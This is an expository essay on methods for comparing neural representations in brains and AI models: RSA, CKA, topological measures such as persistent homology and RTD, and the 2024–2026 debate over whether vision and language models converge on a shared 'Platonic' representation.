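Defenders can reply that RSA is supposed to leave mechanism out. In 2019, Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen likened moving from individual neurons to distances to peeling a layer off an onion. If a later stage of processing can read any weighted sum of the neurons' activity, the way information is spread across the neurons doesn't affect what that stage can read. A philosophical version of the reply holds that a representation just is its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same distances represent things the same way by definition. Kieval takes a middle position, arguing that RSA can contribute indirectly to explanations of mechanism by picking out idealized causal patterns that a network and a brain share.

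Dujmović and colleagues accept part of this reply and say that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They accept ignoring how activity is spread over neurons, but object to ignoring which properties of the stimulus a system responds to. Their objection seems right if the aim is to explain how a brain recognizes objects. It is less damaging to a structural realist, who claims to know only the relations. The modulation effect is harder for the realist to accept, because the ordinary network and the pixel-reading network have nearly the same distances on images with the pixel and very different ones on images without it. Even someone who identifies representation with distances must therefore specify the inputs before saying whether these two networks represent alike.

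### Vowels as an independent reference

Researchers can rarely tell whether their choice of inputs has led them to a wrong answer, because they don't know independently how the inputs should be arranged. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in speech. A vowel's first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, depend on how high and how far back the tongue is. These two frequencies place each vowel at a point in a plane, and standard signal processing can measure them without using any of the models under comparison.

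Khaous and Wisniewski took recordings in fifteen languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories, and averaged the activations for each category. They then used RSA to compare the distances between categories in 27 representations with those in the formant plane. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90. Conventional descriptions of the sound spectrum, which involve no learning, scored 0.85, untrained networks scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33.

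The advantage of learned representations over conventional ones was thus small, and the choice of vowels could outweigh it. In English, the gap between a representation from a speech model and one from the sound spectrum was 0.0545. When Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of the 28 English categories at random, the gaps from two draws differed by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed the average gap by only 0.005.

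The results also depended on the categories and vowels used. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make weak representations look better than they are. In Polish, excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced the conventional representation's lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

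Some rankings nevertheless survived. The table shows how well they agreed, as a rank correlation, when the researchers changed one choice.

| What changed | Ranking of models | Ranking of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Distance function for the formants | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Whether to exclude vowels shorter than 100 ms | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Which 14 English categories | 0.93 | – |
| Which 5 English categories | 0.54 | – |

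Claims that one model captures vowels better than another were fairly secure, provided there were enough categories, but claims that models capture one language's vowels better than another's were not. When the researchers ranked languages by the gap between a speech model and a conventional representation, the correlations were only about 0.5 for both choices. The ranking of models is also stable partly because any sensible choice puts trained models above untrained ones. Without the untrained networks and the image model, agreement falls to 0.84 for 14 categories and 0.31 for five.

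The figure of 0.146 also needs care, because five categories give only ten distances and the score is bound to be unstable. The standard deviation of the gap falls from 0.144 with five categories to 0.023 with twenty, partly because any two draws of 20 from 28 share at least 12 categories. The result on the choice of categories also comes from English alone. But five is a realistic number, since Spanish has five vowel categories in this data. The choice between RSA, CKA and Procrustes mattered less than the debate over them suggests. All three ranked the 27 representations almost alike, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, though these fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 without the untrained networks and the image model.

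### Why no invariance group selects the inputs

Better invariances could not have helped, because an invariance group specifies which transformations of the columns of X to ignore and places no restriction on how inputs are selected or averaged. A rotation, for example, acts on the columns and turns X into XQ. Selecting inputs, or averaging them by category, acts on the rows and turns X into SX, where each row of S specifies which inputs to keep or average. Since S(XQ) = (SX)Q, two representations that differ only by a rotation still do so after any selection or averaging. The converse fails, because two representations can match on SX and differ on X, as the ordinary and pixel-reading networks nearly do.

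For some measures, the distance between two inputs depends on which other inputs we include. Adding a fifth photograph changes the Mahalanobis distance between the cat and the dog, because it changes Σ, but their Euclidean distance stays at 3.

Even if the true structure covers every possible input and any selection is only a sample of it, as a realist might respond, we still need a probability distribution over inputs to say how similar two networks are. Exact sameness doesn't require one, since two networks either have the same distances for all inputs or do not, but in practice we only ever find degrees of similarity. To compare the ordinary and pixel-reading networks overall, for example, we have to decide how much weight to give images with the pixel. The training data could supply the distribution for two networks that learned from the same images, but a monkey and an image classifier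 have no training data in common. The distribution then has to come from the researcher's question, such as how the two systems respond to the scenes that monkeys normally see.

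## Topological summaries of representations

Topological data analysis records how many separate groups the points of a representation form, whether they surround a hole, and at what distance each of these features appears. It discards most of the individual distances between points. This may appeal to a realist, because networks trained from different random initializations rarely have matching distances but might still have the same groups and holes.

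### Persistent homology on five photographs

Suppose we show network A a fifth photograph, of a bus, and its activation vector is (5, 6), just beyond the truck's. Persistent homology, the standard topological method, starts with the five points unconnected and a distance threshold of zero. As the threshold grows, we connect every pair of points within that distance of each other. When three points are all connected to one another, we fill in the triangle between them, and we fill in larger sets of mutually connected points in the same way.

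| Threshold | New connections | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | truck–bus | Five groups become four |
| 3 | cat–dog, car–truck | Four groups become two |
| 4 | cat–car, then dog–truck | The first leaves a single group; the second completes a loop |
| 4.5 | dog–bus | Completes a triangle with the truck, which we fill in at once |
| 5 | cat–truck, dog–car, car–bus | Filled triangles cover the loop |
| 6.4 | cat–bus | None |

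The result is a list of intervals called a barcode. Here, four groups merge into others at thresholds 2, 3, 3 and 4, and one loop lasts from 4 to 5. Larger samples can also enclose voids, like the inside of a ball.

The four connections that merge groups form a minimum spanning tree, which links all the points without a loop and with the smallest possible total length, here 12. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 algorithm builds such a tree by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and accepting a pair only if earlier pairs have not already linked its two points. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which uses these trees to compare vision and language models, gives a short proof that the algorithm accepts exactly the pairs that merge groups. A rejected pair would only have linked two points already in the same group, so leaving it out does not change the groups.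 At every stage, the unfinished tree therefore has the same groups as the full set of connections. When two pairs are equally far apart, as at threshold 4, a fixed rule must decide which comes first, but the lengths in the tree are the same either way.

*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) points out that the merging thresholds in this part of the barcode are the same as those of single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest gap between them. For a thousand inputs, these thresholds keep only 999 of the 499,500 pairwise distances.

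### Deforming any sample into any other

Continuous deformations preserve almost nothing about a finite sample in two or more dimensions, because we can move its points one at a time. To move a point, we choose a path around the others and push a small patch of the space along it, leaving everything outside a narrow strip around the path fixed. Kankaanrinta (2024), in *On the n-transitivity of the group of equivariant diffeomorphisms*, credits Michor and Vizman with the general theorem that in any connected smooth space of at least two dimensions, some smooth deformation carries any n distinct points to any other n distinct points, in any order. On a line, points cannot pass one another, so the middle one of three stays in the middle.

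The three earlier networks therefore have the same topology. A deformation can swap the dog and the truck, which turns A into C. If we add three columns of zeros to A, another deformation moves its four original photographs to the equidistant positions they have in B. These deformations preserve only the number of points, much as in Newman's objection. Labeling the points and allowing only smooth maps doesn't change this, because the theorem still holds under both conditions.

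Every usable topological summary of a finite sample therefore depends on a metric and a scale. The barcode above uses Euclidean distance, and each of its features exists only over a range of thresholds. Halving unit 1's activation is a continuous deformation, but it changes the thresholds at which the four original photographs merge from 3, 3 and 4 to 2, 2 and 3. A realist who takes such a summary to be the structure of the sample is still committed to the reality of distances, though of fewer of them.

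### The space behind the sample

A topological realist can reply that the structure belongs to a continuous space of activation vectors, and that the sample only provides evidence about it. On this view, distances help us estimate the topology but are not part of it. This is a good reply in some cases. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a study of grid cells, neurons involved in navigation, whose joint activity forms a donut-shaped surface. The surface's two dimensions correspond to those of the space the animal moves through.

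The reply works only for a continuous family of inputs, and the result depends on which family we choose. The set of all possible pixel values is connected, and an image classifier is normally a continuous function, so the set of activation vectors it can produce is connected too, whatever it has learned. To find separate clusters, we have to restrict the inputs, for example to natural photographs. Language models pose a more basic problem because their inputs are sequences of discrete word fragments. Texts of limited length produce only finitely many activation vectors, so the deformation argument applies to the whole population and not just to the sample.

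The sample must also be dense compared with the gaps and holes we want to find. Suppose a network places 12 evenly spaced orientations of a striped pattern on a circle of radius 1. Neighbors are 0.52 apart, so a loop appears at 0.52, and it lasts until 1.73, when triangles cover the center. That is fairly clear evidence of a ring. If one direction is stretched tenfold, the curve is still topologically a ring, but its opposite sides connect before neighbors along it do, and the longest-lasting loop runs only from 5.0 to 5.3. Sampling more orientations would bring the long-lasting loop back. More data can therefore make up for a poor choice of metric, but the amount needed grows quickly with dimension. Placing ten points along each direction takes 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

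Finally, there must be a suitable space to estimate. Neuroscientists often speak of a "neural manifold". A manifold is a set that looks like flat space near each of its points, so a curve that crosses itself is not one. Lin and Kriegeskorte caution that whether a given population of neurons has a manifold is an empirical question.

### Compressing small and large distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte do not try to remove distances entirely. Their topological version of RSA replaces each distance d with

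- 0 if d is at most a lower bound l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and an upper bound u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

With l = 3 and u = 5, the five photographs' distances of 2 and 3 become 0, the distance of 4 becomes 0.5, and those of 5 and 6.4 become 1. Setting l to 0 and u to the largest distance only rescales the table. Moving the bounds close together leaves little more than a list of which inputs are neighbors. In their analyses, Lin and Kriegeskorte first replaced the distances with their ranks and set the bounds as percentiles.

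They compressed the extremes partly because differences among very small distances may be mostly measurement noise. Differences among very large distances may also be accidents of a particular brain or network, because once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, moving them farther apart doesn't help. They compare this to a storage room, where related things have to go together but unrelated things can go in many different places.

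The test used brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images of faces, objects and places. Each of eight visual regions in one person was matched to the region whose average table among the other 23 people was closest, and the match was correct if both were the same region. The best bounds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, but many others did about as well, including those of ordinary RSA. Settings that emphasized topology did not differ significantly from those that emphasized geometry (p = 0.434). Settings that registered only whether two images were very close neighbors did worse than both.

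The second test was to identify which layer a table came from, using ten copies of a nine-layer image network, All-CNN-C, trained from different random starts. Lin and Kriegeskorte added random noise to the distances. Topological and geometric settings again did about equally well with little noise, but the geometric settings did better at noise levels of 0.2 or more. The paper's abstract calls topology-sensitive measures robust to noise, which is one of the main reasons for the method, and this result counts against it. A likely explanation is that errors in individual distances partly cancel out over a whole table, and discarding distances loses some of that effect.

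Lin and Kriegeskorte say their results do not support replacing geometric descriptions with topological ones in general, but they also conclude that topological descriptions capture most of the information that distinguishes regions and layers. That conclusion seems too strong if "topological" has its usual meaning. A table of distances between 62 images covers 1,891 pairs, and most continuous deformations would change even a crude division of those pairs into near and far. The experiments show that the smallest and largest distances are largely redundant for recognizing a region, but not that brains or networks share a topology.

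### Representation topology divergence

Networks A and C have identical barcodes for the four original photographs, because a barcode does not record which photograph is which. In 2021, Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced representation topology divergence (RTD), which uses the labels:

1. Divide each network's distances by their 0.9 quantile, the value that 90 percent of them do not exceed.
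2. Make a combined table containing the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. At any threshold, this table connects two inputs if either network does.
3. Measure how far the formation of groups and loops in the first network lags behind their formation in the combined table, and add up the differences.
4. Repeat with the second network and average the two totals.

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, simplify the calculation by considering only groups. If w and w′ are the two tables and MST is the total length of a minimum spanning tree, the first total becomes

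MST(w) − MST(min(w, w′)).

For A and C, the rescaled tree has length 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2 in each network. The tree for the combined table has three edges of length 0.6, which total 1.8, so the divergence is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The table below compares this with CKA, where a higher score means more similar.

| Compared with A | Linear CKA | RTD-Lite (0 means no difference) |
|---|---|---|
| A, with unit 1 halved | 0.80 | 0.26 |
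| B, where all photographs are equally far apart | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| C, where dog and truck have changed places | 0.24 | 0.20 |

C is the least similar to A under CKA and the most similar under RTD-Lite. A and C have no closest pairs of photographs in common, but in each network the pairs merge soon after they form, so the difference lasts only over a short range of thresholds. In the comparison with B, the two totals being averaged are 0 and 1, because the combined table is identical to A's.

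Tulchinskii and colleagues tested RTD and RTD-Lite against CKA on artificial data. In one test, they distributed 500 points over one to five concentric rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring one. Unlike CKA, both measures tracked the number of rings. In another test, they split a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters, placed these around a circle of radius 10, and compared each arrangement with the original cloud. As the number of clusters grew, RTD steadily rose and RTD-Lite steadily fell, while CKA changed erratically.

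Researchers disagree about how to interpret these opposite trends. Tulchinskii and colleagues explain the fall by saying that many clusters around a circle tend to form one cluster again. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, call it anomalous. Both readings are defensible. Going from two clusters to twelve makes the data less like a single cloud because there are more groups, but also more like one because the distance between neighboring clusters shrinks from 20 to about 5. CKA was not designed to count rings or clusters, so it is not surprising that it does badly on data designed to vary only in those numbers.

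Wang and Hu's tests on trained networks are more informative. They compared ten small eight-layer image networks on 5,000 photographs. CKA gave the highest similarity scores to layers at similar depths, as one would expect, but a symmetric version of RTD-Lite gave irregular results, sometimes placing an early layer closer to the last layer than a middle one. The topological measures showed a sharp change at the final pooling layer, which combines information from the whole image, but CKA did not. Wang and Hu also object that RTD has no upper limit and can grow with the number of inputs, and that a few outlying pairs can account for most of the total.

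Their alternative, normalized topological similarity (NTS), takes every pair in either network's spanning tree and calculates the rank correlation between the two networks' distances for those pairs, or between the thresholds at which the pairs become connected. Scores run from −1 to 1. Wang and Hu tried it on 17 language models with 1,000 questions and answers. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, so it hardly separated one family from another, while NTS scores were more spread out. One of the models was a version of DeepSeek-R1 made by further training a Qwen model. It was similar to the Qwen family by NTS but rather unlike it by CKA.

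Known ancestry is a better test than artificial clusters, because it does not presuppose that clusters matter. But Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best, and they standardized the activations before calculating NTS. If they calculated CKA without standardizing, some of NTS's advantage may come from reducing the influence of a few very large activations. It is also not obvious that a model should still represent things as its parent did after training that changed its behavior.

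### What discarding distances gains and loses

The clearest benefit of topological summaries is that researchers can use them to test theories that predict only a topology. For example, a theory might predict that a brain area represents orientations as a ring, without predicting how far apart they are. Countless distance tables fit that prediction, so Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that ordinary RSA cannot test it directly. They also describe a curve shaped like an 8, sampled at 40 points. Pulling the crossing slightly apart turns two holes into one but barely changes the distance table. It greatly changes the shortest routes through neighboring points, because the crossing no longer provides a shortcut.

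This sensitivity has a drawback, because adding a single input can create a shortcut too. Suppose a photograph of a dog sitting in a truck lands at (3, 4), halfway between the dog and the truck in network A. The animals and vehicles now merge at a threshold of 2, before the cat joins the dog, and the loop disappears even though the distances between the original photographs have not changed. Lin and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that topological descriptions can depend even more on the choice of stimuli than geometric ones do.

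Other differences are lost in a topological summary. If a brain represents horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than slanted ones, it spaces them farther apart on the ring, but the ring's topology is the same. Bending can also leave a barcode unchanged, as *From Geometry to Topology* (2021) shows with a triangle whose widest angle varies. In network A, the cat, the dog and the car form a triangle with a right angle at the cat. If we open that angle until the three photographs lie on a line, the distance from dog to car grows from 5 to 7. The barcode still has merges at 3 and 4 and no loop, and NTS between the two arrangements is 1, the maximum.

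This change may affect what the next layer of the network can compute. Before it, a straight line could separate the cat from the other two photographs, so one unit with a suitable threshold could respond to the cat alone. Afterwards the cat lies between the dog and the car, and no such unit can separate it from both. Topological measures miss this change, as does rank-based RSA, which gives 1 for these three photographs. Linear CKA gives 0.95. Adding inputs helps RSA more than it helps topological measures, because the order of all the distances in a dense sample nearly determines its shape, while the spanning tree keeps only n − 1 distances for n inputs.

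## The dispute over what converges across models, 2024 to 2026

If networks that learned from different data share a structure, a realist can argue that the structure existed independently of them. Between 2024 and 2026, five groups of researchers looked for shared structure in vision and language models. All five used the same 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, but they reached different conclusions, mainly because they compared different relations among the pictures.

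### One statistical model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world. On this view, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" come from the same reality, which a capable enough network can recover from either. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues liken their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories come closer to the truth.

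To test it, they gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured nearest-neighbor overlap. For each picture, they listed the k other pictures with the closest activation vectors, and they did the same for each caption among the other captions. The score is the fraction of entries that match between a picture's list and its caption's list, averaged over all 1,024 pairs. In network A from the earlier examples, with k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbor is the dog and the car's is the truck. Multiplying unit 1 by 1.5 leaves all four nearest neighbors unchanged, so the overlap with A is 1. Halving unit 1 changes all four, so the overlap is 0, although linear CKA is still 0.80.

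With k = 10, language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, while unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

They had tried CKA first and found only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That may be true, but their hypothesis characterizes a representation by the inner products of all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones. Their experiment therefore tested a weaker claim than the one they proposed.

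They support the stronger claim with a mathematical argument. Suppose the world is a series of distinct events, and pictures and text each record every event in a code of their own, with nothing lost. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together or come from unrelated times. The best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

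where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 1.4. Changing the code from pixels to words changes none of these probabilities, so both learners arrive at the same inner products, up to the constant. The constant cancels when we calculate distances, so the learners agree on every distance. But a real caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs lossless records, and they found that more detailed captions raised the agreement.

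### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what scores unrelated representations would get. One can find out by shuffling the captions, which leaves both representations intact but destroys the pairing between them. Neighbor overlap then averages k/(n − 1) for n inputs, whatever the models are. Linear CKA behaves differently. Its average over all shuffles is

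√(R₁R₂) / (n − 1),

where R₁ and R₂ are the participation ratios, or effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, two representations that use 20 dimensions each get an average CKA of 0.02 by chance, and two that use 300 dimensions get 0.29. Wider layers can use more dimensions, so larger models can appear more alike even when they have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues call this the width effect.

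Chance can account for an entire similarity score, as it does for networks A and B in the earlier example. Their linear CKA is 0.79, and shuffling B's photographs never changes it, because the photographs are all equally far apart in B.

The depth effect comes from the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest score. Researchers do this because they rarely know which layers should correspond. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average. In simulations with unrelated representations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

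Their remedy, calibration, corrects for both effects:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, in the same way for all its layers, and again keep the highest score. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1. Gröger and colleagues applied this rescaling to the 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability.

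| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbors.

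The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the contrast in names suggests, because a correlation of 0.45, though lower than 0.86, is not zero. Gröger and colleagues also argue that models disagree even on short distances, because CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel showed no agreement after calibration. But if the kernel is too narrow, every representation produces nearly the same matrix, so all shuffles score close to 1 and calibration returns zero whether or not the distances agree.

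### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the highest score across layers can itself remove a trend. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model now appears less aligned. This comparison may be unfair because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which are those that use the most dimensions, and these may not be the layers that produced the raw score. Neighbor overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance score is the same for every layer.

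Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Trend in highest CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

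When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, but their explanation may be incomplete. On LLaMA-1, they predicted that the trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed again, to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend in either direction.

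A more basic difficulty is how to treat extreme activations, which affects neighbor overlap as well as CKA. Language models have a few extremely large activations, and Huh and colleagues cut these off before comparing models. With this step, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled each activation vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So for this family, whether larger models look more or less like vision models depends on how researchers treat a few outliers. A realist needs a reason to ignore those outliers other than the clearer trend, such as evidence that the network does not use them.

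### Coarse and fine neighborhoods

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 pictures are about the nearest one percent, a rather broad neighborhood. If the set contains only a few cars, any two models that recognize vehicles will place them close together. In a set of millions, a vision model's nearest neighbor for a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the 1,024 pictures as starting points but searched for their neighbors in much larger sets. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

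| Pictures searched | Overlap at k = 10 | Overlap at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The overlap stayed about the same when k grew with the set so that the lists always contained the nearest one percent. It also fell much less between two vision models or two language models, remaining between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, which shows that a larger set does not by itself eliminate agreement. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance in a set of 15 million. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, two identical representations would agree at every scale.

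Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. With k fixed, each input's k nearest neighbors lie closer to it as the set grows, so a smaller disagreement between the models can remove a neighbor from the shared list. In their test on a different collection of images, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. For lists of 10 and 100 neighbors, the overlap depended almost entirely on k/n, the ratio of list length to number of images. This explains why the score falls, but the low overlap is still evidence against fine-grained convergence, because models that ranked all distances alike would have an overlap of 1 in a set of any size.

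The effect of capability depends on scale too. In a set of one million pictures, better language models no longer overlapped noticeably more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the advantage returned when k was one percent of the set. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison on 1,024 pictures to 55 language models, including recent ones. When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued for two measures closer to what language models train on, everyday sentence completion and text prediction. All the comparisons used DINOv2 vision models, so the overlap may have stopped rising because those models had reached their limit.

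To see what vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues had another model write long captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of its value between two vision models, while RSA reached 51 to 58 percent. Longer captions increased the similarity up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. They describe this using *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

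Their figures divide less neatly into coarse and fine. RSA calculated within each class was 77 to 85 percent as high between vision and language models as between vision models. For class averages, RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to agreement between vision models, then, vision and language models agreed about as well on the details within a class as on the arrangement of the classes. The contrast between kinds of model is clearer. Language models from different families had within-class RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, so their fine structure is stable, but they share much less of it with vision models.

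Neighbor overlap has another flaw when images and captions are not paired one to one. If we add eleven captions for the same image, the nearest neighbors of each will be other captions of that image instead of captions of different images. The overlap then falls even though neither model has changed, so Koepke and colleagues treat the fall as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence about the models.

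### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike CKA, neighbor overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores how far away they are. Comparing "local" with "global" measures therefore mixes two differences, as Junwon You and colleagues point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They used four measures to separate the two differences.

| | Which inputs are related | How far apart related inputs are |
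|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbor overlap | Neighbor overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Overlap of spanning trees | Overlap of spanning trees, weighted by agreement on distance |

Overlap of spanning trees is the share of edges that the minimum spanning trees of two representations have in common. For the weighted versions, each shared neighbor or edge counts

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

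where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 0.9 quantile. The tolerance τ controls how exact the agreement has to be. With τ = 1, an edge twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. With τ = 0.1, it counts only about one thousandth.

Both unweighted measures showed above-chance agreement for all of the same 204 pairs of models, and both generally rose with model size after calibration. Requiring the distances to match reduced the scores by almost the same amount at both scales.

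| Tolerance τ | Local score retained | Global score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller τ automatically causes some loss, because it lowers the weight of every edge whose lengths are not identical. The advantage of larger models also faded as τ became smaller, which is more informative. Junwon You and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video with text, and when they used another definition of distance that accounts for how the activations vary around each input. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

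The global half of this conclusion is doubtful, because a spanning tree consists largely of nearest-neighbor relations. When Kruskal's algorithm reaches the edge between the cat and its nearest neighbor, the cat is not yet connected to anything, so the algorithm adds the edge. The same is true of every input, so the tree links each one to its nearest neighbor, as long as no two distances are equal. In the earlier example with five photographs, three of the tree's four edges are nearest-neighbor links (cat–dog, car–truck and truck–bus), and only the cat–car edge connects the animals with the vehicles.

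Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor edges made up about 88 percent of the tree edges that vision and language models shared. This probably explains most of the 0.968 correlation that Junwon You and colleagues found between their local and global measures. Nearest-neighbor edges make up about 85 percent of each model's tree, so the 88 percent figure is unsurprising, but it also means that a measure based on these trees can capture little global structure. The remaining edges, which link one cluster of neighbors to another, still overlapped more than chance in at least 93 percent of pairs. The trees therefore share some global structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

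### From neighbors to distances

Shi and colleagues argue that the studies conflict because they test relations of different strength. One relation is stronger than another if we can work out the second from the first alone. For example, we can work out the order of a set of distances from their values, but not their values from the order. If no two distances are equal, the relations in the dispute stand as follows, with the strongest at the top.

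| Relation among the inputs | Where it enters the dispute |
|---|---|
| All distances | The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA and Procrustes distance in Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances | RSA with rank correlation |
| Edges of the spanning tree | The global measure of Junwon You and colleagues |
| Each input's k nearest neighbors | The experiments of Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues |

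The last two rows are not in order of strength, because neither relation determines the other. Building the tree requires comparing the cat–car distance with the dog–truck distance, but each list of neighbors ranks only distances from one input. We also cannot identify the cat's fifth-nearest neighbor from the tree. Both relations follow from the order of all distances.

This scheme suits a structural realist better than a series of transformation groups, since neither neighbor lists nor the order of distances corresponds to a group acting on activation space. It also lets us ask which relations two models share, rather than whether they share *the* structure. But the ordering holds strictly only for exact agreement. Identical distances guarantee identical neighbors, but models with similar distances need not have similar neighbors. For example, halving unit 1 in network A gives a CKA of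 0.80 but a neighbor overlap of 0. A trend in CKA therefore doesn't guarantee a trend in neighbor overlap, and the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one only when agreement is exact.

### Two objectives with the same order of distances

Models might agree on neighbors but not on distances because each has learned the same order of distances on a different scale. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen. Imagine a finite set of inputs and a table K of inner products between unit vectors that describes how they are related. The training data consist of pairs, in which an input x appears with a partner y with probability proportional to

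P(y) exp(K(x, y) / t),

where P(y) is how common y is and the temperature t controls how strongly partners resemble each other. Two learners receive such pairs. One minimizes InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss that leads to the idealized learner of Huh and colleagues. The other minimizes the spectral contrastive loss. Under certain conditions on the data, the first learner recovers K as the number of examples grows, but the second arrives at exp((K − 1)/t). In effect, the first learns the logarithm of how much more often two inputs occur together than chance would predict, and the second learns the ratio itself.

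If D₁ is the squared distance between two inputs for the first learner, the second learner's squared distance is

D₂ = 2(1 − exp(−D₁ / 2t)).

With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so the learners agree on all neighbors and on the spanning tree. The proportions differ, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive. (Another of their theorems, about linear autoencoders, shows that the training procedure can also leave distances undetermined.)

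This is a difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis as Huh and colleagues state it, because they claim that networks with different objectives converge. Here both learners receive the same kind of data from the same world and learn as well as possible, but the distances within their representations depend on the loss a researcher chose. A realist who counts only shared structure as real would have to accept the order of those distances as real but not their sizes.

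The theorem does not seem to explain the gap between actual vision and language models. Shi and colleagues tried to predict one model's squared distances from the other's in 136 pairs of pretrained models, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve, which could undo a distortion like the one in the theorem. In the typical pair, the curve accounted for at most about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch than the line did. The models' distances must therefore differ substantially in order, and not only in scale. In small image networks trained with the two losses on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbors, and a curve removed only about 15 percent of the mismatch left by a straight line.

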